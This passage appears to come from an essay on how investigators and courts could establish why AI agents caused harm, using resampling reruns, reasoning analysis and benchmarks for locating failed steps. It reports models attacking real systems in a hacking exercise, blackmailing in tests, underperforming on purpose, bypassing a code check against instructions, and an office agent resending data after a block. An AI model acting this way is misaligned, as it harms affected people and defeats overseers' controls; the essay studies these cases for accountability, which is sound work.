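With the added signs, the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 mentioned that the target might be real, just before it committed to the upload, rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about as often as before. If a false belief had caused the attack, as the July report suggested, weakening the belief should have made the attack less common.

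The belief did have some effect, however. When the researchers added a line stating that the server was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. Habit also seems to have mattered. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

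Resampling weakened the good news in the July report about the internal research model. The model stopped when it recognised a real company, and the transcript recorded this correctly, but it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. Anthropic points out that a small chance can add up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If it tended to repeat its earlier decisions, it might have carried on indefinitely.

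Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. More evidence that the company was real therefore had no effect, while evidence that the model lacked permission had a large one. The July report said that all three models mostly mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. That accurately summarized what they wrote, but the reruns suggest that the same clear notice would have affected the three models quite differently.

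In these experiments, the invented tool results may not match what the real systems would have returned, and each rerun begins with the harmful steps the model had already taken, which may encourage it to continue. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. I think this underrates resampling, at least for comparing an original transcript with an edited one, because a badly calibrated judge would distort both counts in much the same way.

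### Reasons that are missing and reasons that do nothing

Written reasoning can leave out what caused an answer. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model answered "no" to an ethical question when the user had offered an opinion and "yes" when the user had not. Its reasoning never mentioned the opinion. After further training to make its reasoning more faithful, the model wrote that it was deferring to the user. So developers can make written reasoning better evidence, but someone reading a single transcript can't easily tell how good that evidence is.

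Written reasoning can also state a motive that has little effect on what the agent does. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied a test in which models blackmail somebody. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 passages of reasoning that led to blackmail and reran the model 100 times for each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often the models chose blackmail, according to a summary in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. A prosecutor with a transcript would probably quote those sentences as evidence of motive.

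A model's internal activity might help explain why it acted. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in plain language. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 came with a description suggesting that the environment was real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions.

A better test of tools for reading a model's internal activity is whether they help predict how edits to a prompt would change its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. AI agents with these tools predicted the changes no better than agents that had only read the transcript. For now, the tools can't replace editing the prompt and observing what the model does.

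### Telling a mistake from something worse

Even a good experiment shows only what affects an action, which is not quite the same as a motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes a mistake, where an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where the system knows it is violating the user's intent and proceeds anyway. The distinction matters for oversight because the remedies differ. A filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough for a confused model, but a model deliberately evading control would look for a way round it.

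The essay lists ten cases of worrying behaviour for which researchers found more innocent explanations. In one, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test. It had received a document about what would happen if it scored too well, and often took this as an instruction to underperform.

Investigators can test a suspected motive by predicting what else should happen if they are right. In one case, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a small change to a program, but a check blocked it because of many existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check without fixing the errors, against its instructions. If it was avoiding work, it should have bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did.

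To test whether the model would hide the shortcut, the researchers then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it were trying to conceal the shortcut, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after cheating, but it never did. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, and they warned that the model may have misunderstood the test or recognised that it was being tested.

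These investigations are slow, so a firm could carry them out for a few serious incidents a year, but not for every run that a monitor flags. The methods are also new, and *Model Incrimination* provides six test environments in which investigators can practise them. An edit can change more than the investigator intended, or have no effect on its own but a large one when combined with another edit.

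### Keeping the model as well as the log

Investigators can rerun an AI agent with one detail changed, which is impossible with EgyptAir 990's last flight or a surgeon's operation. But they can do this only if someone has kept more than the agent's log.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full history of messages and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. That may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, because nobody can reproduce their replies exactly. For the office agent, an investigator would want the customer database as it stood at 10:02, the software that applied rule 14, the agent's instructions and settings, and the same version of the model.

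Reyes's firm could keep most of this, but the model usually belongs to the developer, which may change or withdraw it long before a lawsuit begins. A log kept for six years is of little use for resampling if the developer withdraws the model after one. A newer version is a poor substitute because it may respond quite differently to the same transcript.

Developers may also block access to a model for good reason, as OpenAI did with the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. As a result, Wijk and colleagues had transcripts but could not test their explanations on that model. A developer could instead keep such a model on isolated machines, where investigators could rerun it under supervision.

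### Finding the step that went wrong

Rerunning an agent requires choosing a step to start from, which is hard when many agents share a task. Two benchmarks from 2025 measured how well software could do this. Who&When, by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, collected failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2% in naming the exact step. TRAIL, by Deshpande and colleagues, required models to locate and classify the errors in 148 long traces, and the best model scored 11%.

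Those scores are out of date because today's models are far more capable. Work from 2026 also measures somewhat different things. Nian and colleagues note, for instance, that CatchBench compares how detectable a failure is from the evidence available before, during and after a run. AgentMonBench requires monitors to provide evidence about a disputed decision, which is probably easier than step-finding, so its scores can't show how much step-finding has improved.

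Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. People chose these steps by reading the logs, so the scores measure agreement with those readers rather than with experimental results. Researchers could check the labels by resampling, which means correcting the chosen step and letting the agents continue to see whether they succeed.

The earliest such step also may not be the one that matters to a court. In the office case, the leak would not have happened if the agent had queried only Halden Ltd's record in line 2 or stopped after the block in line 4, or if Reyes had refused approval in line 7. Line 2 is the step responsible under the benchmark's definition, but a lawyer might reasonably choose line 7 or the earlier decision to give the agent access to all those records.

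### What the parties would have to prove

Much of a case against Reyes's firm does not depend on why the agent acted as it did. The log shows that Reyes approved her own request, and the email may be enough to prove a breach of contract, whatever caused the retry.

Causation is harder to establish when the parties argue about a particular failure. Suppose the customers say that the firm was careless to give "attachment, rule 14" as the reason for the block, when it could have said that the table contained other customers' data. Resampling could help show whether the wording mattered. Say an expert reruns the agent 1,000 times with each message, and it sends the table again in 620 runs with the original message and 30 with the clearer one. At most about 30 of the 620 would then have happened under either message, so the wording made the difference in at least about 590, or 95%. That is well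 above the usual civil standard of more likely than not. The firm could still argue that the reruns did not reproduce the original conditions, and it might be right.

Knowledge and foreseeability are different, because legally they concern people and firms. An agent cannot be a defendant, so a court would care less about whether the agent "knew" it was breaking a rule than about whether its developer or deployer should have expected it to. Most of the evidence for that is outside the run, so the transcripts of the Anthropic incidents would do little to settle it. A claimant could point to Anthropic's earlier reports that Claude Fable 5 had, in one test, made excuses for price-fixing it had previously called unethical, and that Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic could reply that these cases were milder, and that it had never tested a hacking exercise that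 mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

Even so, the agent's reason for acting can affect who ought to pay, and the eight lines are consistent with two explanations of why the office agent sent the table again. If it took the block for a complaint about file formats, the deployer's vague message looks like the main problem, but if it would have resent the table even after a clear refusal, the developer's training looks worse.

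A claim of defective design needs still more, because American courts often ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable, safer alternative. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. Its staff found the version without this training much more usable, and its safety tests showed only a small difference, so the company released that version. Anthropic now considers leaving out the training a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

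Resampling can add to such evidence by putting other models in the same position. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 committed to uploading its package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 about 80%. A claimant could use this to argue that a safer model was feasible. The defence could answer that the comparison covers only one step and that Opus 4.8 was continuing a transcript another model had written.

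The public knows about the two versions of Mythos 5 only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. To show that the office agent's model had a defective design, the 40 customers would need the same kind of history from its developer, which a complete log from Reyes's firm would not contain.
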